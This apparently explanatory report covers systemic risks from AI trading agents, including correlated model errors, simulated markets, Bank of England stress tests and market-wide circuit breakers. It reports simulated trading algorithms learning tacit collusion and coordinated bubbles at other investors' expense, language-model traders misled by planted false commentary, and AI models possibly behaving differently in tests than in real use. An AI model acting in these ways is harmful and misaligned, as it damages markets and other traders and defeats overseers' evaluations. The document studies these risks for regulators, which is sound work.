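| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest breaker was worse than the middle one on both measures. An operator could not have learned this by testing agents one at a time.

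### Who would run the market, and who would stay

The operator of a market with these safeguards needs a great deal of power, because it has to register the agents, hold their deposits, read the records and decide when to stop trading. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful interests, or the agents themselves, could take control of the safeguards and disable them or turn them against others. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for a governed agent economy, would let a panel of five people change the economy's basic rules by majority vote. The paper acknowledges that it does not specify who governs the panel.

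Companies with something to sell are the most likely to volunteer as market operators. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a governed economy that would run on a digital token from Ruan's own organisation. Google has launched protocols for agents to exchange messages and payments. An operator that earns a fee on every trade has a reason to keep the market open when trading should pause, so the operator also needs an outside supervisor.

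The safeguards could also weaken competition. Safety checks cost money and take time, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that careless agents will undercut careful ones. The preference for first offers makes this worse, because a seller that spends two extra seconds on a safety check could lose the sale whatever its price. Holding offers until a deadline would remove that penalty. Large firms can also afford deposits, certificates and insurance more easily, which could leave buyers with fewer sellers.

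Records of every transaction would help investigators, but they carry another risk. Sellers who could read them would see every rival's prices, much as German petrol stations do. The operator would have to hide recent prices from competing sellers, even though buyers might benefit from seeing them.

Finally, agents need a reason to stay in the market. If it charges 3% to pay for its safeguards, a buyer and seller who already trust each other could save 60 cents on a €20 kettle by trading elsewhere. Each pair that leaves makes the market less useful to the rest, and no single firm can reverse this, which is why Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property. They hope that reliable records and reputations will attract agents, and that buyers will pay more for certified agents. They also raise the possibility of banning trade with unregistered agents. A ban would be the most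 direct solution, but a country would struggle to enforce it against sellers abroad.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised pilots, such as a market for managing energy on a university campus. Such a pilot could show whether the breakers and monitors work. But a university can require every agent on its grid to take part, so the pilot would reveal little about whether agents would stay in a market they were free to leave.

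## Language-model traders that make the same mistakes

When many traders misjudge a share independently, some pay too much and others sell too cheaply, so most of the errors cancel out in the price. Traders that run on similar language models may instead misjudge it in the same direction at the same time. Their errors then add up, even if each agent makes no more mistakes than a human trader.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly language models trade and simulated markets to find out when that similarity does harm.

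### Why adding traders stops helping

Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100. An agent that buys because the share is $20 too cheap moves the price towards its true value. Ross and colleagues call this the corrective part of the agent's action. The remainder is its response to everything else, such as a recent trend, a headline or a shortage of cash. They write the action of agent i as

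aᵢ = λᵢ × G + rᵢ,

where G is the gap between the true value and the price, λᵢ is how strongly the agent responds to the gap on average, and rᵢ is the remainder. A remainder isn't always a mistake, since an agent may have good reason to follow an analyst's opinion. But it moves the price for some reason other than the gap.

Now suppose there are N agents. Each agent's remainder has variance σ², a measure of how widely it varies, and any two agents' remainders have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. What affects the price is the average remainder. To find its variance, add the N individual variances to the N(N − 1) covariances between different agents, each equal to ρσ², and divide by N²:

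Var = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but ρσ² stays the same, so adding agents cannot bring the total below ρσ².

Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance with these figures | Variance if the agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
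| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Averaging 100 of these agents reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that implies an even higher correlation: ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, their correlation was about 0.68.

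### Do better models agree more?

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes between models' answers. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlated failures.

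The paper has too few pairs of models from the same company to show that the company doesn't matter. It lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three such pairs.

The link with capability is stronger, but it also comes from a small sample. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the result may look more certain than it is. The models also ranged widely in capability, from Llama 3.2 3B (35% on MMLU-Pro) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (88%). If the weakest models answered erratically, their answers would not have matched any other model's, and this alone could produce much of the trend. A panel of only strong models would be a better test.

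Higher correlation also doesn't necessarily raise the floor, because the floor is ρ multiplied by σ². If a new generation of models raises ρ from 0.4 to 0.6 but halves σ² from 0.030 to 0.015, the floor falls from 0.012 to 0.009. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that better reasoning could reduce σ², but their regressions show only that ρ rises.

Averaging five answers removes some of each model's random variation, so individual orders would be less correlated than 0.48. This doesn't change the floor, because variation that agents don't share raises σ² and lowers ρ in proportion.

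### When agreement helps the market

Ross and colleagues then put language-model agents into a simulated market for one stock. The other participants were a market maker and noise traders, which buy and sell at random. The stock's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after another third. The agents received a noisy estimate of this value. In each run, all the language-model agents used the same model.

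The larger the share of language models among the traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The models differed mainly in how strongly they traded on a gap between price and value.

| Model | Response to the gap, λ | Average pricing error when every trader used the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

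So correlated behaviour isn't harmful in itself. If every agent has a good estimate and trades on it, their similar trades correct the price faster. However, the simulation gave the agents an estimate of the true value, which real traders have to work out for themselves. It shows that the agents use an accurate estimate well, but it doesn't show that they can produce one.

### When every agent reads the same false commentary

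In another version of the market, each agent also received eight pieces of commentary every round. All eight claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. If a share is worth 120 and trades at 100, an agent that takes 25% off an accurate estimate gets 90 and sells when it should buy.

When every trader was a language model reading the false commentary, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. Every order from the language models moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but when it was false, only 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst, perhaps because it applied the false argument most consistently, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

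A test of one model would have revealed part of this problem. A tester who shows a single agent the false commentary can see it sell an underpriced share, but cannot see how many other traders are reading the same commentary or whether enough other traders remain to buy what the agents sell.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharing the commentary from the effect of its being false, because the neutral comments were vaguer as well as mixed in direction. In a cleaner comparison, half the agents would read that the estimate is too high and the other half would read, in equally forceful language, that it is too low. If their errors then cancelled out, the original effect would be due to the shared direction.

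Using several kinds of model would not protect a market from commentary that all of them read. Ross and colleagues show why by dividing the remainder into a part shared by agents from the same model family, a part shared by every agent, and a part unique to each agent. Suppose the family part accounts for 30% of the variance, the part shared by every agent for 20%, and the unique part for 50%. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. In a large market split evenly among ten families, the average correlation is about 0.23, and adding more families cannot bring it below 0.2. False commentary that reaches every agent increases the part they all share.

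The shared part can also come from how firms set up their agents. In this simulation, it came mainly from giving every agent the same starting portfolio, which made them run out of cash or shares at similar times, whichever model they used.

### Agents that herd less than people

Herding usually means that a trader ignores its own information and copies the traders before it, which is narrower than acting alike. Language models are fairly good at avoiding herding in this sense.

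In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that two economists had run with 32 financial professionals in London. Participants traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which was right 70% of the time. They took turns to trade and could see the earlier trades. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models and averaged the results.

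The agents bought on good news and sold on bad in 61% of decisions in one version of the game and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The agents traded the same way whatever their private signal in 0–9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals. When the agents did this, they traded against the crowd.

In most of their written explanations, the agents valued the asset using only their private signals, so they made the same mistake without copying each other. In one round, a run of sales had pushed the price from 50 down to about 15.5. Two agents would still have bought on bad news, because a 30% chance of getting 100 is worth 30. But the sales were evidence that other traders had received bad news too, and accounting for them would have lowered the estimate to about 7.

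This helps reconcile the Federal Reserve results with those of Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee's agents received different private signals, so trusting their own information made them act differently. The same habit would make agents act alike if they all got their information from one news feed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, cites another study in which models copied analysts' ratings in their prompts. It notes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave aside what happens when many firms use the same model.

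Firms may also have reason to reintroduce herding. In the version of the game where copying others could be profitable, Hansen and Lee told some agents when copying was profitable. Those agents herded in 47% of decisions and earned an average of 15 units of the game's currency, compared with 3.8 for agents without this advice. A firm that tunes its agents for profit would probably also make them herd more.

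When the signals used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone could reveal this fault, but the effect on a market would depend on how many traders used that model. The models in the study are now old, so its figures are a poor guide to current agents.

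### Identical agents that disagree

Agents that share a model don't always act alike. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared two kinds of AI investor in a simulated mutual fund. One kind used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, and the other used DeepSeek's R1 language model.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must decide whether to take their money out now or stay. Leaving pays 1. Staying pays

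[(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)] × 2θ,

where W is how many investors leave and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. Each withdrawal hurts those who stay, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay for it. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else leaves but only 0.79 when the other 29 do. The two choices are equally good when 20 others leave.

When Anand and colleagues tested a Q-learning investor and a language-model investor separately, the two behaved almost identically, staying if θ was above roughly 0.5 and leaving if it was below. They differed only in groups of 30, where the best choice for θ between 0.5 and 0.77 depends on what the others do. The Q-learning investors all left if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above. Some language-model investors left while others stayed, even though they had identical instructions and the model's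 randomness was set to the minimum.

A check of the language-model investors' reasoning in a closely related version of the game found that they almost always calculated correctly how many withdrawals would make leaving worthwhile. But they disagreed about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to choose the outcome best for the group, others expected everyone to play safe, and the instructions gave no reason to prefer either view. So ρ depends on the problem as well as the model. Copies of one model can agree closely when a problem has an obvious answer and give very different answers when several are defensible.

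That disagreement made withdrawals hard to predict, but the Q-learning investors had a more serious problem. In one variation, the fund paid out 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This left the average payoff unchanged, and the language-model investors behaved as before. The Q-learning investors left much too often, even when staying was better whatever the others did. After an investor stayed and lost everything through bad luck, it lowered its estimate of the payoff from staying, and then stayed too rarely to correct that estimate. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either.

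Giving the language-model investors slightly different private estimates of θ made them more consistent. They all left if their own estimate fell below a threshold. A fund manager or regulator may therefore be able to steady such investors by changing the information they receive. But the same remedy may not work for every kind of AI. In an interview about the research, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) reports doubts that language models and Q-learning agents would respond in the same way to swing pricing, a rule that makes departing investors bear more of the cost of their withdrawals.

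### Millions of clients and a few models

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies the estimate of 0.48 to a possible future in which AI agents manage many people's savings. The simulated agents form views about 20 shares, choose a portfolio, check its risk and trade. They are simple programs, not language models, but Kohli sets the correlation of their views to match the measurements by Ross and colleagues.

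Kohli describes the concentration of the market by H, the sum of the squared market shares of the model providers. It is 1 if one provider serves everyone and close to 0 if there are many small ones. If h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances, a very large number of agents is worth

1 / {(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)H]}

independent investors. Kohli uses chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market, to set H at 0.66. With h = 0.4, the result is about 2.0. Even if every client used a different provider, it would rise only to 3.5, because models from different providers still agree.

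In Kohli's simulations, concentration didn't make market-wide falls worse. An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so when agents share opinions, money mostly moves between shares. Automated risk rules caused the market-wide falls. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved them after losing 15%. Each sale pushed prices down further and could trigger more sales, much like the loop in 2010.

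Kohli found that when agents managed 5% of the market, they caused it to lose at least 1.4% of its value in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The table shows how several remedies changed the size of this loss.

| Remedy | Change in the severe fall |
|---|---|
| Spread clients evenly over ten model providers | No measurable change |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limit the agents' share of trading when they trade heavily | −35% |
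| Give clients' risk rules different thresholds | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points, and the combined remedy reduced that extra fall to 2.5 points. In a replay of 2008, the agents made the final fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and began buying back before prices reached their lowest point.

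Concentration mattered much more when one provider failed. Kohli gave every agent using a particular provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false view reached every provider at once, the number of providers made almost no difference, which is consistent with the argument about shared commentary.

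Kohli also concludes that concentration drives crowding into individual shares, but the effect in the simulations was small. Adding providers reduced measured crowding by about 1%, which was within the margin of error, and by about 5% when agents traded more boldly on their views. Tailoring those views more closely to each client reduced it by 10% and 15% in the same two cases. Varying what agents know about their clients may therefore reduce crowding more than varying the models.

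The result about market-wide falls depends on every agent in the simulation using the same risk calculations, whichever provider it has. Concentration therefore can't make the risk rules more alike. If real firms asked a language model to choose the thresholds, clients of the same provider might well end up with the same thresholds. Concentration would then contribute to the sales that Kohli blames on automation.

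An agent's risk rule would probably pass a test of that agent alone, since cutting losses protects its client. The danger depends on how many other agents have the same threshold. A large wealth manager could check this among its own clients, but not among its competitors'. Kohli therefore recommends measuring the combined trades of all the agents, and shows that firms could add up their figures without revealing any client's trades.

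### Speculators that gain by making the same mistake

Shared mistakes can also be profitable for the agents that make them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that observe a share's true value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Each speculator can profit by buying an underpriced share, but buying raises the price and reveals its information.

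Suppose a share is worth $112, its price is $100, and every share that speculators buy raises the price by 10 cents. All speculators pay the final price. If two speculators compete, each buys 40 shares, the price reaches $108, and each earns $160. If both hold back and buy 30 shares each, the price stops at $106 and each earns $180. Holding back is tacit collusion, and it leaves the price further from the share's true value.

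Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms learned to hold back in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to the share's true value, they learned to punish one another. If the price moved too far from its usual level, they all traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profit. When there was a lot of random trading, they held back because of a learning error. Aggressive trading has more variable results, so an algorithm was more likely to get a bad result from it, give it up and never learn that it was worthwhile. This is the hot stove effect. It made the mutual fund's investors poorer, but these speculators earned more because they all made the same error.

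A tester who examined one speculator alone would see nothing suspicious, because a lone speculator in the example above should buy 60 shares, which also takes the price to $106. To detect the collusion, the tester has to run several speculators together and compare their profits with those of competing traders.

All the simulated speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps collusion but isn't essential. They accept that a better algorithm could break collusion that depends on a learning error, but argue that no speculator would want to adopt it, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. That argument seems doubtful for a real market, where a firm might profit for months before its rivals caught up.

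Algorithms that plan ahead may do more damage. In Dou (2026), *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, AI speculators traded alongside investors who bought when prices rose and sold when prices fell. With enough of this trend-following, the speculators learned to buy together and create a bubble, then sell together at the trend-followers' expense. They didn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, points out that regulators usually detect human collusion through communication or shared intent, which may not exist here.

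These results show why trading in a market can be correlated even when no news feed or shared mistake about a share's value explains it. But the speculators were reinforcement-learning algorithms, so a language-model trader might not behave the same way.

### What a panel of models can measure before deployment

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a single agent as a model-risk problem and a group that shares a model as a financial-stability problem. Repeated tests of a single model are relevant to both problems, because they can also show how closely copies of the model agree, though not how closely it agrees with other models.

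| Quantity | What an assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Response to mispricing (λ) and variance of the remainder (σ²) | One model |
| Agreement between copies of a model given the same information | One model, run many times |
| Tendency to follow false commentary or misread a signal | One model |
| Correlation between different models (ρ), and the floor | A panel of models answering the same scenarios |
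| Effect of shared commentary on that correlation | The same panel, with and without the commentary |
| Withdrawals, punishment and coordinated bubbles | Many agents running together |
| Each model's share of trading, common news feeds and common risk thresholds | Records from the firms that use the agents |

A panel is easy to run. Seven models answering 64 scenarios five times each produce 2,240 answers, without anyone connecting an agent to a real market. But 64 scenarios give only a rough estimate of the correlation between any two models. Even if all 64 scenarios counted towards the estimate, a measured correlation of 0.48 would be consistent with a true value from about 0.27 to 0.65.

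The choice of scenarios matters at least as much as their number. Models that disagree about ordinary news may agree in a panic, when every feed carries the same story. Evaluators should therefore include the situations where agreement would be most dangerous, and report the correlation for those separately from quieter ones. They would also have to repeat the measurements as developers update their models.

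Without the firms' records, even a good estimate of ρ is of little use for predicting the likely damage. A correlation of 0.9 may be harmless if the agents make only 1% of trades, while a correlation of 0.3 could matter if they make most of the trades. In Kohli's simulations, the correlation between agents' views was a poor predictor of severe market-wide falls. An index that combined the agents' total trades with public prices and an estimate of how far trades move those prices predicted the falls much better.

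Researchers have tested these ideas almost entirely in simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets, or that recorded coordination between agents from different firms.

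## Central banks' tests of the whole financial system

Researchers usually have to guess how rival firms would respond to a market shock, but a central bank can ask the firms and compare their answers. The Bank of England did this in 2023 and 2024 in its system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES), and it is now experimenting with similar methods for AI agents.

An ordinary stress test examines whether a bank or insurer could survive a severe hypothetical shock. The SWES instead examined how firms' responses to such a shock would affect other firms and the markets they share.

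### How the exercise worked

About 50 firms took part, according to the Bank of England's final report (2024). They included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, and they accounted for more than 60% of trading in gilts (UK government bonds). Officials also spoke to about 20 other firms.

In the scenario, a sudden rise in geopolitical tensions disrupts markets for ten working days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, which lowers gilt prices. The extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaults. The Bank gave the firms a daily narrative and the paths of about 40 prices and other market variables.

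The first round began in November 2023, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. Insurers, funds and other non-banks modelled their losses day by day and said how they would respond. Banks reported how they would lend and trade. The Bank then added up the answers, estimated what firms outside the exercise would do, and looked for cases where firms had wrong expectations of one another.

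In the second round, officials told firms about these mismatches and made the scenario worse to reflect what the firms had collectively said they would do. Corporate bond prices fell further, and firms found it harder to borrow through repo, in which a borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later. The firms then reported how their plans would change.

### Plans that could not all work

The shock led to about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for collateral to cover possible losses on loans and derivatives. Non-banks met most of them with bonds they already owned, but their plans for raising more cash were less sound.

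Many funds expected to borrow more through repo. But the banks generally did not plan to lend more at the start of the shock, and might not even renew some existing loans. A fund's plan and its bank's plan could each have passed a test of that firm alone, and the contradiction appeared only when the Bank compared them.

Corporate bonds had a similar problem in the SWES. Firms wanted to sell them much faster than banks and other investors were willing to buy. The Bank describes this as a "jump to illiquidity", where prices have to fall rapidly before anyone will buy. Suppose ten pension schemes each plan to sell £200 million of bonds in a week when buyers will take £1.2 billion. Any one scheme can carry out its plan, but together they are trying to sell £2 billion.

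Part of this selling came from an earlier safety measure. In 2022, falling gilt prices forced sales by liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowed money to help pension schemes match their future payments. Regulators then told these funds to hold larger collateral buffers. In the SWES, the buffers worked and the gilt market largely coped, but some pension schemes sold corporate bonds when the funds asked them to refill the buffers. The rule made each LDI fund safer but moved some of the selling to a market with fewer buyers. It may still be worth having, but a test of LDI funds alone would not have revealed this effect.

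In *The SWES*, a speech about the results, Foulger (2024) describes behaviour that is rational for each firm but creates risk in combination. The Bank has since acted on some of what it found by opening a facility to lend cash directly to insurers, pension funds and LDI funds if the gilt market seizes up, which no individual firm could have arranged.

### From firms' models to the behaviour of the system

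Supervisors have mostly asked whether each firm manages its models well. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in a June speech to a European Central Bank forum that they must also ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour. In the speech, *Agents of change*, she warned that agents could respond alike to the same trigger and amplify a shock, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. Even a firm with excellent controls may not know how many of its rivals' agents are about to sell.

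Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has made similar arguments for some time. In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that trading algorithms based on neural networks could make markets highly correlated, or learn that amplifying an outside shock is profitable, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024). The simulated speculators that later learned to create bubbles did something close to amplifying a shock. In November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers.

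The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions. It also warns that common technologies and suppliers are connecting financial firms more closely. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks that even if every agent works as intended, agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving less time to respond. It wants safeguards to develop as firms give their agents more authority.

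The Bank has not committed to a system-wide exercise on AI traders. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests, and in April Breeden (2026) replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that such tests are valuable. She described work under way to analyse AI scenarios and include them in cyber and operational tests, but did not promise a separate AI stress test.

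The Bank of England is running a second system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES), on private markets, with 46 institutions. The final report is expected in the first half of 2027, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, so it covers AI mainly as an investment that can lose money rather than as a trader.

The exercise after that could focus on AI. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg story from October, cites one unnamed person who said this was among the options under discussion and another who said the Bank had made no decision.

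### Project Logos

The Bank is already trying out a simulation of AI investors with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which some portfolio managers are language-model agents that divide money between investments as conditions change, while others follow fixed rules.

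The researchers will compare how the two kinds of manager allocate money under controlled conditions. They want to know how the language-model agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

The rule-based managers are a useful comparison because ordinary investors can sell together too. If both groups sell at the same moment, the cause may be the shock itself or a risk limit they share. If only the language-model agents sell, the researchers can change the model, the news or the instructions one at a time to look for the cause. A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* lists two further aims: examining whether agents amplify a shock and exploring ways to change their behaviour. Breeden raises the possibility of building public policy objectives into the agents' own goals. A firm would need a reason to accept this if it reduced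 profits.

The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026. It is meant to produce a proof of concept and a report, so it is still far from being a test that a firm's agent would have to pass.

Logos could let software agents respond to one another thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas the Bank's SWES had two main rounds and took about a year. Prices in a simulated market can also respond to every trade, instead of following a path that the Bank set and adjusted between rounds, as they did in the SWES.

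### How autonomous AI in UK finance is today

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey of AI in October, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter gives these figures for firms that completed the full survey:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
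| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a firm can use several kinds of agent. They measure the share of firms using each kind, not how much money the agents control or whether any of them trade. If the 2% included one very large asset manager, its agents could matter more than those of a hundred small firms.

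Trading itself seems to be less autonomous. The Bank of England's July report found that trading firms mainly use more autonomous AI for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Firms find it hard to predict what the systems will do and to set reliable limits on them when markets change. But according to the report, firms may rely on AI more directly if it starts to beat their existing models in tests.

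Central banks are therefore building market-wide tests before many autonomous agents are trading. This is sensible because they need time to learn how to run the tests, but it leaves them with little real agent behaviour to compare with their simulations.

### Stopping faulty agents across a market

In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of controls that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She compared them to circuit breakers and kill switches but did not say what would trigger them or who would operate them.

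The simplest trigger would be a large price fall. Many exchange circuit breakers already work this way, and nobody has to establish whether AI caused the fall. A new breaker with the same trigger would add little on an exchange that already has one.

A trigger specific to AI would require someone to link a pattern of orders to a faulty model. An exchange sees the orders but not necessarily the language model behind each one. The model's supplier sees the requests that firms send it but not all the orders that follow, and it may see nothing if a firm runs an open model on its own computers. A supervisor could link orders to models with a register of which agents use which model, perhaps compiled from Agent Reliability Profiles, but the register would need to be up to date when the crash began.

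Even then, stopping the agents could make things worse. Suppose that, within an hour, some investors want to sell £100 million of a bond but others want to buy only £80 million. The table gives two hypothetical examples of how AI agents could contribute to this shortage of buyers.

| | Agents are mostly selling | Agents are mostly buying |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' sales and purchases | £60m and £20m | £30m and £50m |
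| Everyone else's sales and purchases | £40m and £60m | £70m and £30m |
| Shortage of buyers before the stop | £20m | £20m |
| Shortage of buyers after the stop | None | £40m |

The second case is quite possible, since language-model traders with accurate information tend to buy underpriced shares. So the operator of an AI-specific stop needs to know whether the agents are buying or selling, and how much. The operator could stop only the agents that use a faulty model, but that would not be enough if several models had received the same false news.

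It is also unclear who should have this power. An exchange can stop trading on its own system almost instantly, but not elsewhere. The FCA can require trading venues to suspend a particular investment, but that is not the same as stopping every agent that runs on a particular model. The Bank has a wider view of the system, but its usual methods are slower. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank would tend to raise a concern with the firms involved first and then with regulators. That approach is reasonable for a risk that builds up over months, but too slow for an event like the Flash Crash, which took minutes.

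Model suppliers could cut off access to a faulty model, but customers who do not use it to trade would lose it too. The Treasury can designate an important supplier to the financial sector as a critical third party, which puts its services under regulators' oversight. The Treasury had not yet designated any when Breeden wrote to the Treasury Committee in April. The regime deals with failures and disruptions of a supplier's services, and may not cover a model that keeps running but gives every customer the same bad advice.

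The most practical arrangement is probably an automatic rule that the authorities agree on in advance and each exchange applies, so that nobody has to diagnose a model during a crash. But this would work only where trading goes through exchanges.

In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the same forum as Breeden's, Tobias Adrian (2026), a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, warns that AI may bring faster trading to markets that lack these safeguards. He says circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private markets, fragmented markets, and over-the-counter markets, where buyers and sellers deal with each other directly.

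The sterling corporate bond market, which ran short of buyers in the SWES, operates largely over the counter. There is no single exchange to pause, so an authority would have to instruct many dealers at once to halt trading. Many bonds also trade too rarely to provide an up-to-date price that could trigger a halt. A halt would hardly help anyway, because the problem is that dealers do not want to buy.

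A pause also does not stop margin calls. A pension scheme that must find cash by the evening and cannot sell its corporate bonds may sell something else in a market that is still open. An authority may therefore do more good by lending cash than by stopping trades. The Bank's new facility lends cash, but only against gilts, so it would not directly help a firm whose only spare assets were corporate bonds.

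### How far a simulated market predicts a real one

The Bank of England considers the SWES more useful for understanding how firms react and interact than for predicting the exact effects of a real shock. The same is likely to be true of simulations of AI traders.

Modellers calibrate a simulation by adjusting its settings until it reproduces something real, such as past price movements. But very different simulations can fit the same ordinary days. Suppose that in one model, every £100 million of sales lowers a bond's price by 1%. A second model behaves the same way until sales reach £300 million, when the usual buyers run out and each further £100 million lowers the price by 5%. If past sales never exceeded £300 million a day, past prices can't show which model is right. For sales of £1 billion, the first predicts a fall of 10% and the second 38%.

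The SWES dealt with this partly by asking banks how much they would buy. That is better than extrapolating from calm markets, but a bank may act differently in a crisis than it told its regulator it would. Officials especially questioned firms whose answers differed from what they had done in past crises.

A central bank's test can miss strategies that firms use in the market. Testers can observe how a language-model agent behaves instead of relying on what its owner expects, but they need to run the agent that the firm actually uses. Small changes in the wording of GPT-4 agents' instructions had large effects on the prices they set, and a bank will not readily hand over the instructions, data and tools that make its own agent profitable. A central bank could require firms to run their agents in a confidential simulation, but firms can still change their strategies afterwards, perhaps to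 exploit what they learned about their rivals.

Logos also concentrates on portfolio managers. High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs were central to the Flash Crash, so a simulation with only long-term investors would probably have missed much of what happened. The SWES was broader, but its participants were mostly large firms, and the Bank had to estimate how other pension schemes would respond.

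Breeden refers to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A trading agent might notice that the companies are fictional or that every price is a round number, and then take more or less care than it would with real money. This would make the results less reliable even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone. Tests with human participants have a similar problem, since every firm in the SWES knew the crisis was imaginary.

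Testers could measure the effect by running the same market with realistic and with obviously artificial details, or by telling some agents that the money is real, and seeing whether the trades change. If they do not, the result is somewhat more trustworthy. A stronger check would compare an agent's simulated trades with its live ones in similar conditions, although live records of a severe crisis will be rare.

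Replaying a past crisis to check a simulation can be misleading when the simulation uses language models, because the outcome may be in their training data. News from 2020, for example, covers the central banks' intervention that March and the markets' recovery. Changing the names and dates may not disguise the crisis. Crises after the model's training ended are a fairer test, but there are few of them, and each new model may have been trained on news of the most recent one.

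The SWES findings have had one partial test, an energy shock caused by conflict in the Middle East in early 2026. Gilt prices swung sharply. The Bank of England reported in July that the gilt and repo markets had kept working, although hedge funds had made the swings larger by reducing their borrowing. This fits the SWES findings that the gilt market had become more resilient and that firms' collective actions amplify shocks. But the shock differed from the one in the scenario, and firms may have prepared better because the exercise had exposed their mistaken expectations about repo. The episode also provides little evidence about whether corporate bonds would run short of buyers, the most worrying result of the SWES.

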